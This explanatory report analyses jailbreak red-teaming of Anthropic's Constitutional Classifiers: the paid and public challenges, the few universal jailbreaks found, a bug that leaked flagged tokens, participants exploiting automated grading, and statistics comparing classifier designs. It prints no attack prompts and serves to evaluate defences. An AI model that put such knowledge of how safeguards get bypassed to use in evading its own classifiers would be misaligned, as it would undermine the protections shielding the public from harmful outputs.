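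In the first test, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, and required 23.7% more computation.

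The second test was open to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article about the system, 339 people got past at least one of eight questions, and together they spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

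That single success established more than all the failed attempts because it proved that the worst case for this classifier, under the rules of the test, was a complete failure. The 3,700 hours measure the work of first finding the method, which anyone who obtains it later can skip. Anthropic points out that in normal operation it could notice repeated attempts and update the classifiers, whereas in the test it deliberately left them unchanged. The test also told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

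Live tests also uncover faults outside the classifier. In the first live test, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens of text after the classifier had flagged it, which made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues also concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the automated grading, by getting high scores for long or harmless answers. A simulation of the classifier alone would have missed the programming error and might have counted those answers as successful attacks.

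Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. It counts a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight questions, the method gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The last column of the table adds a 95% range for each rate, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | 95% range |
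|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| The same idea, plus a check of the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The clearest gain is fewer false alarms. The last design refused 0.05% of ordinary conversations, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to computation. The evidence that it is harder to break is much weaker. If it were just as vulnerable as the first design, tests of this size would still come out at least this well about 15% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because one person's attempts resemble each other, and the questions and payments changed between tests.

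As of January 2026, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the last design in more than 1,700 hours of testing. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, that result is compatible with a rate of about one every 570 hours. In the public test of another design, people found one in 3,700 hours. If the last design were only as strong as that one, 1,700 hours of testing would still produce none about 63% of the time.

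The result also depends on who takes part. Participants in the paid test of the third design found no method that made the guarded model answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside that program found universal jailbreaks against the same design, with substantial effort and automated tools.
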